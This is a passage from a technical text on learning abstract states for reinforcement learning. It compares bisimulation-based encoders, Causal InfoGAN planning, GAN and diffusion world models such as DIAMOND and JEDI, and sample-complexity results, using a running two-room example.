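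However, the action values come from a Q-network that the agent has to train first. Biza and colleagues report that the model tended to collapse without these values. The table also grows with the square of K. An agent that chooses single moves in the two rooms needs 200 labels and five actions, so its table has 200,000 transition probabilities.

### Fitting distances to behaviour

DBC takes another route to bisimulation. It trains the encoder so that the distance between two abstract states equals the difference in how the two situations behave. The agent pairs each step in a batch with a step from a shuffled copy of the batch, and minimises

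(‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖₁ − |rᵢ − rⱼ| − γ · W₂)².

Here ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between the components of the two abstract states. W₂ is the Wasserstein distance between the two predicted distributions of the next abstract state. It measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. For two bell curves of the same width, it is the distance between their centres.

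If two images of the two rooms differ only in a random picture, their target distance is zero, so the encoder learns to ignore the picture. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues tested the method on a simulated highway and on simulated bodies with natural videos playing behind them. They found it much more robust to such distractors than methods that reconstruct images.

The distance depends only on the actions the current policy takes, whereas exact bisimulation considers every action, so it can merge states that should stay separate. For example, under a good policy, the cell to the left of the goal and the cell below the goal both lead to a reward of 1 and the end of the trial. The distance between them is therefore zero, even though the agent must move right from one and up from the other. The value loss also trains DBC's encoder, which gives some protection against this.

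Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, examine a related flaw. In their example, the policy chooses between two actions with equal probability in each of two states. The first action earns 1 in one state and 0 in the other, and the second action does the reverse. The average reward is ½ in both states, so the usual distance is zero. They replace the difference between the averages with the average difference over all pairs of actions, which is ½. With γ = 0.99, the total distance becomes 0.66. Comparing either state with itself also gives an average difference of ½, so a positive distance no longer proves that two states differ. Their training loss largely avoids this problem by comparing individual state-action pairs.

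They also let training adjust the relative weight of reward differences and next-state differences, which earlier methods fixed in advance. They added the new distance to two existing methods, tested them on nine image-based control tasks and three robot-arm tasks, and reported clearly better policies. They used only three random seeds for each control task.

### When bisimulation distances collapse or explode

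*Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, 2021) shows that DBC is especially vulnerable to rare rewards. If every stored reward is zero, setting all distances to zero makes the loss zero. The theory normally guarantees that two states' values differ by no more than their distance, so an encoder with all distances at zero can represent only a constant value. Since the encoder and the policy learn together, the encoder may merge states before the agent has found the reward that separates them.

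The opposite failure, in which learned distances grow too large, is also possible. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no true distance can exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100. But DBC's loss doesn't enforce this limit, and the learned world model can predict next states that are further and further apart, which in turn raises the targets. DBC also uses one distance between abstract states and a different one inside W₂, so earlier proofs that a unique solution exists don't apply.

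Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong propose three remedies. They limit the size of the abstract states to prevent explosion. They add an inverse model that predicts the action from two successive abstract states, which gives the encoder something to learn without rewards. To encourage exploration, they also give the agent an extra reward for reaching situations that its world model predicted badly. With these changes, the agent solved control tasks with distractors on which earlier methods failed.

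### Bisimulation without distances

Freed and colleagues avoid distances altogether. Their method, VIBES, keeps most of Dreamer but replaces the image loss. At each step, it maximises

log p(xₜ | xₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) − log p_adv(xₜ | full history) + log p(rₜ | xₜ, aₜ).

The first term is the world model's prediction of the next abstract state. The second is the prediction of an adversary, a network that receives all earlier observations and actions. If the encoder drops information that helps predict the next abstract state, the adversary predicts that state better than the world model does, and the gap counts against the encoder. The last term requires the reward to be predictable from the abstract state.

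An encoder that kept everything would also satisfy these terms. To encourage the encoder to drop distractors, VIBES limits how much information its abstract state can carry by fixing the state's length and adding a fixed amount of noise. Huang and colleagues use a similar limit in their work on skills. If each component lies between −1 and 1 and the noise has standard deviation σ, a component can carry at most ½ · log₂(1 + 1/σ²) bits, which is 3.3 bits for σ = 0.1 and 6.6 bits for σ = 0.01.

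Freed and colleagues compared methods on six control tasks from the Distracting Control Suite, in which videos play in the background, the robot's colour changes and the camera moves. Returns can reach 1,000. The scores are averages after 500,000 environment steps, measured with background videos that the agents had not seen in training.

| Method | What trains the abstract state | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
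| VIBES | Rewards, next abstract states and the adversary | 701 ± 29 |
| VIBES without the adversary | Rewards and next abstract states | 606 ± 27 |
| HRSSM | A bisimulation-based loss | 599 ± 58 |
| VIBES with an image loss | Rewards, next abstract states and images | 417 ± 49 |
| DreamerV3 | Rewards, next abstract states and images | 277 ± 10 |
| DBC | Bisimulation distances and values | 68 ± 12 |

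The fairest comparison is between VIBES and the version with an image loss, because they share an architecture. Adding the image loss lowered the average score by 284 points, although it slightly raised the score on one task, in which a two-legged robot walks. DBC finished last, which suggests that an objective designed to ignore distractors does not guarantee that the trained encoder will ignore them.

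Reconstruction did better when the background stayed still during each trial. In two robot-arm tasks set against photographs of real rooms, DreamerV3 scored 607 and 851, and VIBES scored 562 and 757. The differences were not statistically significant, and VIBES used 3.3 million parameters, compared with 10.5 million for DreamerV3. DreamerV3 evidently had enough capacity to store the rooms as well as the task. Its abstract states tended to cluster by room, while those of VIBES clustered by the positions of the gripper and the object.

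VIBES still depends on rewards. If they are all zero, a constant abstract state satisfies its objective, just as it satisfies DBC's. If the reward changes, the agent has to learn the abstraction again.

### Learning skills and abstract states together

To learn the bisimulation for skills described earlier, Huang and colleagues cut recorded trajectories into segments of equal length and train several networks on them together. One network assigns each segment a skill, and a low-level policy learns to reproduce the segment's actions from that skill. The encoder produces an abstract state at each boundary, and the world model uses it to predict the reward and the next boundary. An image-style decoder still rebuilds the observations within each segment, but it also receives the earlier observations, so the abstract state doesn't have to contain their details.

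To reach a goal, a planner samples many sequences of skills, scores them in the world model, and samples again near the best ones. The agent runs the first skill and then plans again. On six navigation and object-handling tasks, it succeeded in 60% of trials on average, second to the 71% of a method that learns values and proposes subgoals. Its highest success rate was 95%, in a medium-sized maze with a simple moving point. It reached 49% in a large maze with a four-legged robot, where the best method reached 91%, and 25% in moving a cube, where the best reached 68%. So the planner can work with learned skills and abstract states, without a value function, but it falls well behind the best methods on harder tasks.

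The encoder never receives the goal, so a single abstraction has to serve every goal in the training data. This makes the encoder more reusable than VIBES.

### Keeping what actions can affect

An inverse model needs no rewards, but a weak one can fail to distinguish different states. Suppose an encoder labels the columns of the two rooms A, B, C, A, B, C and so on. The labels before and after a move are enough to tell left from right, but cells three columns apart get the same label. Multi-step versions give the network a later observation and train it to predict the first action that led there. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) points out that the designer must then choose how many steps to look ahead, and that a poor choice can leave out information needed for control. Its method, action-bisimulation, replaces the reward difference in the bisimulation distance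 with a term from an inverse model.

Inverse models also depend on how the agent collected its data. Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, trained one in a maze with an added noise variable. The encoder ignored the noise when the policy that collected the data had almost ignored it, but kept the noise when the policy had reacted to it, because the noise then helped to predict the action.

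They found a different leak when they tested DBC. They added five noise variables to the position in a maze and rewarded the agent for approaching a fixed goal. DBC largely ignored noise that was redrawn at every step, but its abstract states were much more sensitive to noise that changed gradually.

Exact bisimulation would drop both kinds of noise, but training removes fresh noise much faster than gradual noise, which explains the difference. Suppose two images differ only in a noise variable, by an amount e. The abstract state contains a copy of that variable, and a fraction ρ of it survives each step. The rewards agree and the predicted next states differ by ρe, so the target distance is γρe. For fresh noise, ρ = 0, so the target is immediately zero. With ρ = 0.99 and γ = 0.99, the target is still 0.98e, so each round of fitting removes only 2% of the noise. Bastankhah and colleagues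 confirmed that the world model had learned to predict the gradual noise. Videos and camera movements also change gradually, which may help explain DBC's low score in the table.

They recommend training with empowerment, which measures how reliably an observer could identify an agent's skill from its result. Formally, it is the maximum mutual information I(Z; S⁺ | s₀) between the skill Z and a later state S⁺, starting from state s₀. In practice, the agent runs a random skill, a second network predicts the skill from the first and last states, and the agent earns a reward when the prediction is correct. Noise that no skill can influence doesn't help the second network predict the skill.

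In a maze, with a simulated four-legged robot and in an image-based kitchen, the variance of the resulting abstract states was at least roughly 1,000 times greater for relevant variables than for gradual noise. Policies trained on these fixed abstract states also received more reward than policies trained on the raw, noisy states. The comparison with DBC used only the maze. The proof that empowerment keeps every relevant variable assumes that those variables change without randomness and that there are enough routes between states.

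"Relevant" here means relevant to control, but a task can also require information that isn't. If the simulator put the goal in the two rooms in a new cell for each trial, the goal's position would affect neither the agent's movements nor the door. It would therefore count as noise under the definition that Bastankhah and colleagues use, although the reward depends on it. A similar problem may have arisen in a task where a robot arm must touch a randomly placed target. VIBES scored 930 on this task, and none of the methods compared with it scored above 598. Freed and colleagues suggest that many methods concentrate on what the agent can move and under-represent the target.

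### Choosing a signal and spotting failures

| Situation | Reasonable first choice | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rare rewards, few distractors | Rebuild the observation | Small but important objects disappear |
| Frequent rewards, many distractors | Predict rewards and next abstract states, with a limit on information | The abstraction fits only this reward |
| Rare rewards and many distractors | Predict next abstract states, add an inverse model and reward exploration | Collapse before the first reward |
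| Many later tasks, few distractors | Rebuild the observation | The model grows with the detail in the images |
| Many later tasks, many distractors | Empowerment, or training on many goals at once | Variables the agent cannot affect disappear |
| Long tasks that a planner will solve | Learn skills and abstract states together | Skills fail at fine control |

The two-room example belongs in the third row. Training with an inverse model encourages the encoder to keep the agent's position and the key even before the agent has reached the goal. The random picture doesn't help predict actions as long as the policy doesn't depend on it.

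A falling transition loss is a poor sign of progress, because collapse also lowers it. The distances between abstract states in a batch are more informative. If they shrink towards zero along with the transition loss, the encoder is collapsing. If the reward loss is no lower than the loss from always predicting the average reward (0.001 in the earlier example), the abstract state contributes nothing to the reward prediction. Explosion is easier to detect, because distances rise above the largest value that the rewards and γ allow.

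A variable missing from the abstract state often looks like randomness. Suppose the encoder has dropped the key, and the agent held it in half of its stored attempts to go through the door. The world model will predict a 50% chance of getting through, even though the simulator's door is never random. To check for this, one can train a second predictor on the full history, as VIBES does. If it predicts rewards or next abstract states clearly better than the world model, the abstract state is missing information. But this test can miss a variable that the encoder has dropped completely and that doesn't affect any stored reward, because neither prediction depends on it. The simulator test described earlier for the picture also works here. If giving the agent the key doesn't change the abstract state, the encoder has dropped the key.

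## Learning the abstraction with a generative adversarial network

All the methods above learn from the agent's recorded actions, and most also need rewards. Causal InfoGAN needs neither. It trains on pairs of observations (o, o′) that occurred within a few steps of each other, and its generator learns to produce similar pairs from abstract states. Kurutach and colleagues reasoned that a generator can produce realistic pairs only if its input captures which observations can follow which, and a planner needs that information.

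### From noise to a readable code

Let G be the generator of a GAN, D its discriminator, and z the random noise that G turns into an observation. Training seeks

min over G, max over D: V(G, D) = E[log D(o)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))].

E is the average over real observations in the left-hand term and over noise in the right-hand term. The discriminator's updates raise V and the generator's updates lower it. If the generated observations match the real ones exactly, the best discriminator always outputs ½, which gives V = −2 ln 2, or about −1.39.

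A GAN that has learned from images of the two rooms might produce perfect images, but nothing in V encourages a readable link between z and their content. Whether the agent holds the key could depend on a tangled combination of every number in z. InfoGAN, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2016, gives the generator an additional input x and changes the objective to

min over G, max over D: V(G, D) − λ · I(x; G(z, x)).

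The mutual information I(x; o) = H(x) − H(x | o) measures how much seeing the image reduces uncertainty about x, and λ sets its weight. With four equally likely labels, H(x) is 2 bits. The mutual information is then zero if the generator ignores the label and 2 bits if each label produces recognisably different images.

Calculating it exactly requires the probability of each label given an image, which nobody can compute for a large neural generator. InfoGAN therefore trains another network, Q(x | o), to estimate this probability, and uses the bound

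I(x; G(z, x)) ≥ E[log Q(x | o)] + H(x).

The bound holds because wrong probabilities can only lower the average log probability of the correct label. For example, if Q always gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the bound is 2 + log₂ 0.9 = 1.85 bits. Q maps an observation to an abstract state, so it is an encoder. It is unrelated to the action values of Q-learning.

### Generating two observations at once

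InfoGAN's code describes single images, but planning also requires information about what can happen next. Causal InfoGAN therefore gives the generator two consecutive abstract states. One round of training works as follows.

1. The program draws an abstract state x from a fixed distribution P(x), and the next abstract state x′ from a learned transition model T(x′ | x).
2. The generator turns x, x′ and noise z into a pair of observations (o, o′).
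3. The discriminator receives real and generated pairs and estimates the probability that each is real.
4. Q estimates x from o and x′ from o′.
5. The program updates all the networks, including T.

The full objective is

min over G and T, max over D: V(G, D) − λ · I(x, x′; o, o′),

with V(G, D) = E[log D(o, o′)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z, x, x′)))].

In practice, training replaces the mutual information with the lower bound

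I(x, x′; o, o′) ≥ E[log Q(x | o) + log Q(x′ | o′)] + H(x, x′)

and adjusts Q to raise it. Since the discriminator receives pairs, two realistic images are not enough. An image of the agent in the left room without the key, followed by one of it in the right room, never occurs in the data, so the discriminator can learn to reject that pair.

The same Q has to encode both observations, because mutual information does not depend on what the labels are called. Suppose label 1 means "left room without the key" and label 2 means "left room with the key" for x, while the meanings are swapped for x′. The generator could learn both conventions and produce the same pairs, with the same mutual information. But a planner that reached label 2 and then looked up what can follow label 2 would treat an agent without the key as if it held one. A single Q gives each label the same meaning in both positions,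 so the planner can chain transitions.

Kurutach and colleagues assume a deterministic environment, an assumption that the random picture on the wall of the two rooms would badly violate. Suppose there are four labels. If they stand for combinations of room and key, and the label changes in 2% of pairs, H(x, x′) is about 2.14 bits, with 2 for x and 0.14 for the change. If they stand for four groups of 25 pictures, x′ is independent of x and H(x, x′) is 4 bits. The noise z can then supply the room and the key, so the generated pairs are equally realistic. The objective therefore favours sorting the images by picture, which a planner doesn't need. Kurutach and colleagues did not test their method with such a distractor.

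### Labels, yes-or-no facts and coordinates

The designer chooses the form of the abstract states before training, and this choice also determines how planning works.

| Abstract state | Transition model | Planning method |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot: one of N labels | A table of N × N probabilities | Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm |
| Binary: N yes-or-no facts | A network that receives the current facts and a random "abstract action" | Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm |
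| Continuous: N numbers | A random change around the current state, whose size a network predicts | A straight line from start to goal |

With one label for each of the 200 combinations of cell and key, the one-hot table has 40,000 entries. Eight yes-or-no facts are enough to distinguish the same combinations, since 2⁸ = 256. They resemble the "cup on table" facts that classical planners use, but the method learns them from data.

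The binary transition model predicts each fact separately, so it needs the random abstract action a to make facts change together:

T(x′ | x) = E over a of [the product of T(x′ᵢ | x, a) over all facts i].

Suppose one fact is "in the left room", another is "in the right room", and the agent goes through the door with 50% probability. Half the time, two independent 50% predictions would put the agent in both rooms or in neither. If a single random value of the abstract action a decides whether the agent goes through, both facts change together. This abstract action need not correspond to anything the real agent can do.

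For continuous states, x′ equals x plus a Gaussian change with mean zero, and an extra loss keeps these changes small. If the system can make any small change, every short step along a straight line between two states should be feasible, so a planner can follow the line without searching. The loss also discourages a continuous state from following a random picture, because the state would then jump at every step.

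P(x) is uniform in all three versions, so if training fully succeeds with one-hot labels, each label must cover about the same share of the recorded images. With four labels, each would cover about a quarter. If the agent held the key in only 1% of the images, no label could stand for "has the key" alone. Even the 16 combinations of four binary facts would each cover about 6% of the images, which is still too large a share. An abstraction learned this way therefore depends heavily on how often exploration reaches each situation.

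### Encode, search, generate

To plan, the program encodes an image of the current situation and an image of the goal as abstract states, searches for a path between them, and uses the generator to turn the path into observations. With discrete states, the search treats a transition as possible if its probability exceeds a small threshold. The result is a walkthrough, a sequence of observations in which each should be reachable from the one before within a set number of steps. It contains no actions, so a separate controller has to carry it out.

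Q worked well as the encoder when the observations were coordinates, but it was unreliable on real images. For these, Kurutach and colleagues instead searched for the abstract state whose generated image came closest to the real one:

x*(o) = the x that minimises ‖o − G(z, x, x′)‖² for the best choice of x′ and z.

This brings back the weakness of reconstruction losses, which give the large picture on the wall far more weight than the small key.

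When the observations are coordinates, the generator builds each one in the walkthrough from the previous one. Small errors accumulate when this is done with images, so the program instead generates every image directly from the planned abstract states and keeps z fixed throughout. It produces many candidate walkthroughs with different values of z and keeps the one that a separate classifier rates as most plausible.

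### Planning for a particle in two rooms

Kurutach and colleagues tested planning on tasks in which a particle moves on a plane. In the "tunnels" task, a solid wall separates an upper room from a lower one, and a narrow passage connects the left and right halves of each room. In the "door-key" task, described earlier, a marker in the observation is 1 if the particle holds the key and 0 otherwise. The "rescaled door-key" task is the same but uses a marker of 0.1 instead of 1. A hand-written checker counted a plan as feasible if it obeyed the walls and the door, or correctly reported that no path existed.

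| Task | K-means | Temporal K-means | Spectral clustering | Causal InfoGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnels | 12.25% | 7% | 8.75% | 98% |
| Door-key | 100% | 100% | 60% | 98% |
| Rescaled door-key | 0% | 0% | 20% | 97% |

The three methods other than Causal InfoGAN all group observations by straight-line distance. K-means, for example, places cluster centres to minimise the average squared distance from each point to its centre. In the tunnels, a point just above the wall is very close to one just below it, so K-means puts them in the same cluster and the resulting plans go through the wall.

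Arithmetic also explains the two door-key rows. If the particle holds the key half the time, separating "key" from "no key" reduces the average squared distance by 0.25 when the marker is 1. Splitting a space 2 units wide down the middle reduces it by the same amount, so using a cluster to separate by key is as effective as using it for position. When the marker is 0.1, separating by key reduces the average by only 0.0025, and K-means uses its clusters for position instead. Causal InfoGAN learns from which pairs of observations occur, not from the distances between them, and the same pairs occur whatever the scale of the marker. It learned a binary variable for holding the key, and that this variable changes only near the key's location.

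Kurutach and colleagues adjusted the random exploration that produced the data. In the tunnels, they started many trials near the narrow passage so that enough of them would go through it. In the door-key tasks, they made the steps about 0.3 units long instead of 0.05, so that a particle could reach the key and then carry it to the door in a single trial. The distance covered by a random walk grows with the square root of the number of steps, so drifting a distance of 1 takes about 11 steps of 0.3 but about 400 steps of 0.05. Without these adjustments, the data might contain very few of the decisive transitions, and the theory of exploration shows how much exploration it can take to find them.

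They also used the checker to choose settings and decide when to stop training, but a real task usually has no such checker. The results show that the method can recover structure from data with good coverage and simple observations, which is easier than learning it from images.

For images, Kurutach and colleagues used Nair and colleagues' recordings of a robot poking a rope at random. They removed the background and converted the images to greyscale. Each abstract state consisted of seven numbers, and they planned by following a straight line between two states. To score the plans, they trained a classifier to tell whether two images were consecutive or came from different runs. Over 57 tasks, Causal InfoGAN's plans scored clearly higher than those of an ordinary GAN or an InfoGAN. The same classifier had picked the best of 400 candidates for each task, so the scores are better for ranking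 the methods than for judging how many plans a robot could follow.

### From generated plans to a robot

Wang, Kurutach and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robotic Manipulation through Visual Planning and Acting*, added the missing controller, an inverse model that outputs an action to get from the current image to the next one in the plan. Causal InfoGAN can learn from images alone, which are easy to collect, while the inverse model also needs recorded actions.

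In a simulated task with two blocks on a table, the data contained 30,000 transitions, of which only 2,000 were labelled with the action. The combined method succeeded in 90% of 50 new tasks. Wang and colleagues compared it with batch reinforcement learning, which learns action values from a fixed set of recorded transitions. With images, 2,000 labelled transitions and a reward based on the distance between encoded images, batch reinforcement learning succeeded in 14% of tasks. A reward based on the true distance raised this to 16%, and also labelling all 30,000 transitions raised it to 42%. It did best when it received the blocks' true positions instead of images, succeeding in 76% of tasks with 2,000 labelled transitions and 74% with 30,000.

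Most of reinforcement learning's failures came from misjudging an action's value and pushing blocks off the table. The generator never produced a plan in which a block left the table, so the controller never had one to follow. However, the success criterion was lenient, since blocks could be as far as 0.5 units from the goal on a table 1.5 units wide.

In a second simulated task, a wall stood between a block and its goal. The inverse model alone pushed the block straight towards the goal and succeeded in 45% of 20 tasks. It succeeded in 90% with automatically chosen plans and 95% with plans that a person chose. The generator sometimes added extra blocks to the scene, so the automatic method used an object detector to reject those plans.

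Wang and colleagues then used a real robot to move a rope around obstacles. Because straight-line planning tended to send the rope through the obstacles, they replaced it with A*, a search algorithm that uses the estimated remaining distance to choose which paths to extend. They also let the transition model favor some directions over others. At each point the search sampled 50 possible next states, and a separate classifier removed implausible transitions. In a version where people moved the obstacles between trials, the generator also received an image of the obstacles alone. It had to draw only the rope, and the program then added the obstacles.

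The movable obstacles were too hard for the method. About 15% of the plans looked plausible, and the robot successfully carried out 20% of those, or about 3% of all plans. In many of the others, the program had encoded the goal image wrongly, or the generated images showed the rope breaking mid-plan and rejoining elsewhere. Wang and colleagues had about 12,000 images, only 2,000 of them with robot actions, and expected more data to help considerably. They also note that a person can spot most of these failures in the generated images before the robot moves, which isn't possible with a policy that outputs only actions.

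### Why the networks fail on images

Q encodes some goals wrongly because it is trained only on generated images, the only ones whose correct abstract state is known. Kurutach and colleagues found that when the images were high-dimensional, Q classified generated ones accurately but real ones poorly. It had overfitted, meaning that it relied on peculiarities of its training images. This is a serious flaw because the encoder has to work on real observations.

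The discriminator overfits too. Generated images share small flaws, and a discriminator can use those flaws to classify the images as fake, regardless of whether the transition they show is possible. Wang and colleagues found that their discriminator rated all generated images as fake, so it could not separate good plans from bad ones. Both teams had to train an additional classifier to do this.

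The generator can also collapse, producing only a few kinds of sample. This differs from the representation collapse described earlier, which affects encoders. V penalises a generator for samples that the discriminator recognises as fake, so for a while a generator can do well with a narrow range of convincing images. If it never draws the agent with the key, no plan can include fetching the key. The mutual information term gives some protection, because Q cannot tell the labels apart if they all produce the same image. But each label could still produce only one image, omitting most of the situations the label should cover. Kurutach and colleagues found that very small abstract states made collapse more likely.

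Raising λ strengthens the link between abstract states and images, but Wang and colleagues found that values above 0.1 made the images too poor for the controller to follow. They got better results by starting at 0.01 and adding 0.01 every five passes through the data.

Three researchers who worked on Causal InfoGAN soon moved away from GANs. *Hallucinative Topological Memory for Zero-Shot Visual Planning* (Liu, Kurutach and colleagues, 2020) describes generative models with structured abstract states as tricky to train, and their plans as often low in visual quality. Its method generates many possible images of an environment with a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that learns by rebuilding its training images. Each generated image becomes a point in a graph, and Dijkstra's algorithm searches for the shortest path from start to goal.

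A network trained with a contrastive loss determines the weights of the graph's connections. It receives an image and several candidates, only one of which came soon after it in the data, and learns to give that candidate the highest score. A high score means a short connection. In simulated tasks, Liu and colleagues obtained more convincing plans and higher success rates than with earlier visual planning methods. The drawback is that the planner now searches through images instead of a small set of abstract states, and the compact description exists only inside the network that scores the images.

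### GANs as simulators

Others used a GAN without planning over abstract states. In *Learning to Simulate Dynamic Environments with GameGAN*, Kim, Zhou and colleagues (2020) trained a generator to replace a game's program. The generator takes the current image, the player's action and random noise, and produces the next image. A recurrent network carries a summary of the game from step to step. An optional memory records what the generator has drawn at each location, so that a maze looks the same when the player returns.

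GameGAN's training tries to address the weaknesses described above. One discriminator evaluates single images, another evaluates longer sequences, and a third evaluates whether two successive images fit the action. The third is trained partly on real images paired with the wrong action. Kim and colleagues kept a mutual information term because generators with extra inputs tend to ignore their noise input. They also added a small reconstruction loss, which made training more stable.

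The GameGAN paper tested simulators by training agents inside them and scoring the agents in the original games. In a version of Pacman, a random policy scored −0.20 and an agent trained in the real game scored 3.02. Agents trained in GameGAN scored 1.99 without the memory and 1.13 with it. An agent trained in Ha and Schmidhuber's World Model, an earlier simulator based on an autoencoder, scored 1.24. In a shooting game that counts as solved at 750 points, the World Model's agent scored 1,092, while GameGAN's agents scored 724 without the memory and 765 with it.

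The version with the memory did worse in Pacman because the simulator sometimes let agents walk through walls. Agents learned to run into the walls, which often led to an early death in the real game. A simulator can therefore produce sharp, consistent images and still get a rule wrong that matters to the agent.

Kim, Philion and colleagues dealt with the unreliable encoder in *DriveGAN* by training an encoder on real images from the start. An autoencoder and a GAN share an image decoder, so the encoder learns to produce codes from which the decoder can rebuild real images. The code consists of a grid of numbers for what is where in the scene and a single vector for its general appearance, such as the weather. A separate network then learns how actions change the code, while the encoder stays fixed.

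Weakening the KL term, which keeps the codes close to a simple distribution, improved the rebuilt images but made the changes from one code to the next harder to learn. The code that reproduces images best may therefore not be the best one for prediction.

DriveGAN learned from several datasets, including 160 hours of real driving. The main measure was Fréchet Video Distance, which compares generated videos with real ones and is lower when they are more alike. On real driving, DriveGAN scored 518, GameGAN 801 and the original World Model 2,796. Replacing only the World Model's autoencoder with DriveGAN's reduced its score to 592, so most of the improvement over the World Model came from the autoencoder. In a driving simulator, the same replacement reduced the World Model's score only from 1,663 to 1,139, while DriveGAN reached 282, so DriveGAN's method of predicting changes mattered more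 there. These scores measure how realistic a video looks, which doesn't establish whether an agent can learn from it, as GameGAN's walls show.

### Diffusion takes over the generator's role

Diffusion models have since replaced GANs in much of this work. To train one, a program adds random noise to a real image, and a network learns to recover the original. To generate an image, the network starts with pure noise and removes it in several steps. Alonso, Jelley and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion for World Modeling*, turned this into a world model called DIAMOND by also giving the network past images and actions. Its training loss is

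‖D(noisy oₜ₊₁, noise level, past observations, past actions) − oₜ₊₁‖²,

where D is now the denoising network. The loss is an ordinary squared error with a fixed target. There is no discriminator to overfit and no contest between networks to keep in balance. Alonso and colleagues chose diffusion because such models follow their inputs well and can represent several possible outcomes without collapsing to a few of them.

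A network trained with squared error usually makes blurred predictions when the future is uncertain. If it predicted the next image of the two rooms in a single step, it would minimize its error on the wall by predicting the average of all 100 pictures. A diffusion model avoids this by removing noise in stages. At high noise levels, its output is still close to the average. As the noise decreases, the image increasingly resembles one particular picture, and the remaining steps fill in its details.

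DIAMOND predicts pixels and has no compact abstract state. Alonso and colleagues argue that compression can remove small but important details, such as a distant traffic light. They tested DIAMOND on Atari 100k, a set of 26 video games that limits the agent to 100,000 actions per game, or about two hours of play. On a scale where 0 is a random policy's score and 1 is a human player's, DIAMOND averaged 1.46, a record at the time for agents that learn entirely inside a world model. Each run took about 2.9 days on one graphics card, and all the runs together took just over a year of computing time.

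Later work has moved diffusion from pixels to abstract states. Dreamer 4, a successor to DreamerV3, also makes its predictions by removing noise. *JEDI* (Lim, Shah and colleagues, 2026) goes further by using the denoising loss to train the encoder. The encoder turns an image of 12,288 numbers into an abstract state of 1,024. The network then learns to remove noise from the next abstract state, given four past abstract states and the actions. A second loss trains the abstract state to predict rewards and the end of the game. JEDI never rebuilds an image, so like other methods that predict the next abstract state, it has to avoid representation collapse.

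The denoising loss adjusts the encoder only through the past abstract states and not through the target, because otherwise the encoder could reduce the loss by making every target the same. The encoder learns at 0.3 times the speed of the denoising network, and a smooth limit keeps every number in the abstract states between −3 and 3. During training, the program randomly gives the denoising network either encoded states or its own predictions, to prepare it to predict several steps ahead.

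| Method | Mean score | Interquartile mean | Hours per run on an A100 processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEDI, better of two batch sizes for each game | 1.450 | 0.688 | 38 |
| JEDI, batch size 32 | 1.361 | 0.609 | – |
| JEDI, batch size 64 | 1.358 | 0.618 | – |
| DIAMOND | 1.459 | 0.641 | 98 |
| DreamerV3 | 1.134 | 0.504 | – |
| TWISTER | 1.621 | – | – |

The interquartile mean averages the middle half of the scores, so a few very high scores can't dominate it. Lim and colleagues report that JEDI beats DIAMOND on this measure, but this depends on choosing the better batch size for each game. With either batch size fixed across games, JEDI falls slightly below DIAMOND on both averages. JEDI has a much clearer advantage in computation, using 43% less memory than DIAMOND and predicting more than three times as fast with the same number of parameters. TWISTER, a world model that uses a contrastive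 loss instead of diffusion, has the highest mean of all, so diffusion isn't essential for good results on these games.

JEDI and DIAMOND have similar average scores but differ widely on individual games. In *BankHeist*, JEDI scored 926 and DIAMOND 20, but in *Kangaroo* JEDI scored 963 and DIAMOND 5,382. JEDI gained most in games where DIAMOND had barely improved on random play, many of which involve shooting and a large choice of actions. Lim and colleagues suggest that a smaller input may make it easier to learn a policy in such games. JEDI's lower scores in other games are consistent with Alonso and colleagues' warning about missing details, but no experiment has isolated that cause.

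Diffusion models have replaced GANs for generating observations or abstract states, but JEDI lacks the features that made Causal InfoGAN useful for planning. JEDI represents an abstract state as 1,024 numbers, which are not labels or facts that Dijkstra's algorithm could search. Its agent learns a policy for one reward from predicted trajectories, so a new goal would require further training. Causal InfoGAN needs only an image of the new goal, provided that its encoder can map the image to the right abstract state.

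Lim and colleagues also tested other ways of training the encoder on five of the games. A separately trained autoencoder, similar in principle to DriveGAN's, gave the worst results. Preventing the denoising loss from adjusting the encoder also made results worse, as did replacing that loss with a direct prediction of the next abstract state, though less so. Adding an image reconstruction loss made them slightly worse. Beyond Atari, they tested JEDI only on four tasks in a three-dimensional world similar to Minecraft, where it did better overall than an earlier diffusion model with a separately trained encoder.

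## Why learning an abstraction can take so many trials

An abstraction ought to make learning cheaper. For an agent that sees its states directly and keeps a separate table entry for each one, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* gives the standard result. To find, with high probability, a policy within ε of the best return, the agent needs a number of trials proportional to

|S| · |A| · H³ / ε²,

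where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and H is the number of steps in a trial. Apart from logarithmic factors, no algorithm can do better in the worst case. If an encoder reduces the 20,000 images of the two rooms to 200 states and nothing else changes, the number of trials should fall a hundredfold.

That calculation assumes the agent already has the encoder. Choosing one from a set of candidates also takes data, and the theory measures how much by ln|Φ|, where Φ is the set of encoders the designer allows. For a network with 1,000 weights of 16 bits each, ln|Φ| is about 11,000, regardless of the number of images. If the designer allowed every way of sorting 20,000 images into 200 labels, ln|Φ| would be about 106,000 and would again grow with the number of images. So the reduction in data depends on having a set of candidates that is small but still contains a good encoder.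 Collecting the data needed to choose among them is a bigger difficulty.

### The encoder and exploration need each other

Misra, Henaff and colleagues (2019) describe a circular dependency in *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning*. An agent needs data from all over the environment to learn a good encoder, but it needs a good encoder to collect that data efficiently.

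As noted earlier, an agent that never picks up the key has no images from which its encoder could learn that the key matters. Exploration, in turn, depends on what the agent has learned to recognise. Many methods send the agent towards situations it has rarely seen, which works only if it can recognise the ones it has seen often. An agent that stands still in the two rooms for 50 steps sees about 40 different pictures on the wall, so if it counts images, it records about 40 new situations. With richer observations, counting becomes useless. Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, points out that an agent in a very large state space may never meet the same state twice.

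An obvious solution is to alternate between using a rough encoder to reach a few new states and using data from those states to improve the encoder. But errors can compound, which *Reinforcement Learning under Latent Dynamics* (Amortila, Foster and colleagues, 2024) identifies as the main obstacle to proving that such a method works. If the encoder wrongly merges two states at step 5, the agent may only ever visit one of them, and the data for step 6 will then include nothing reached from the other.

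### A combination lock

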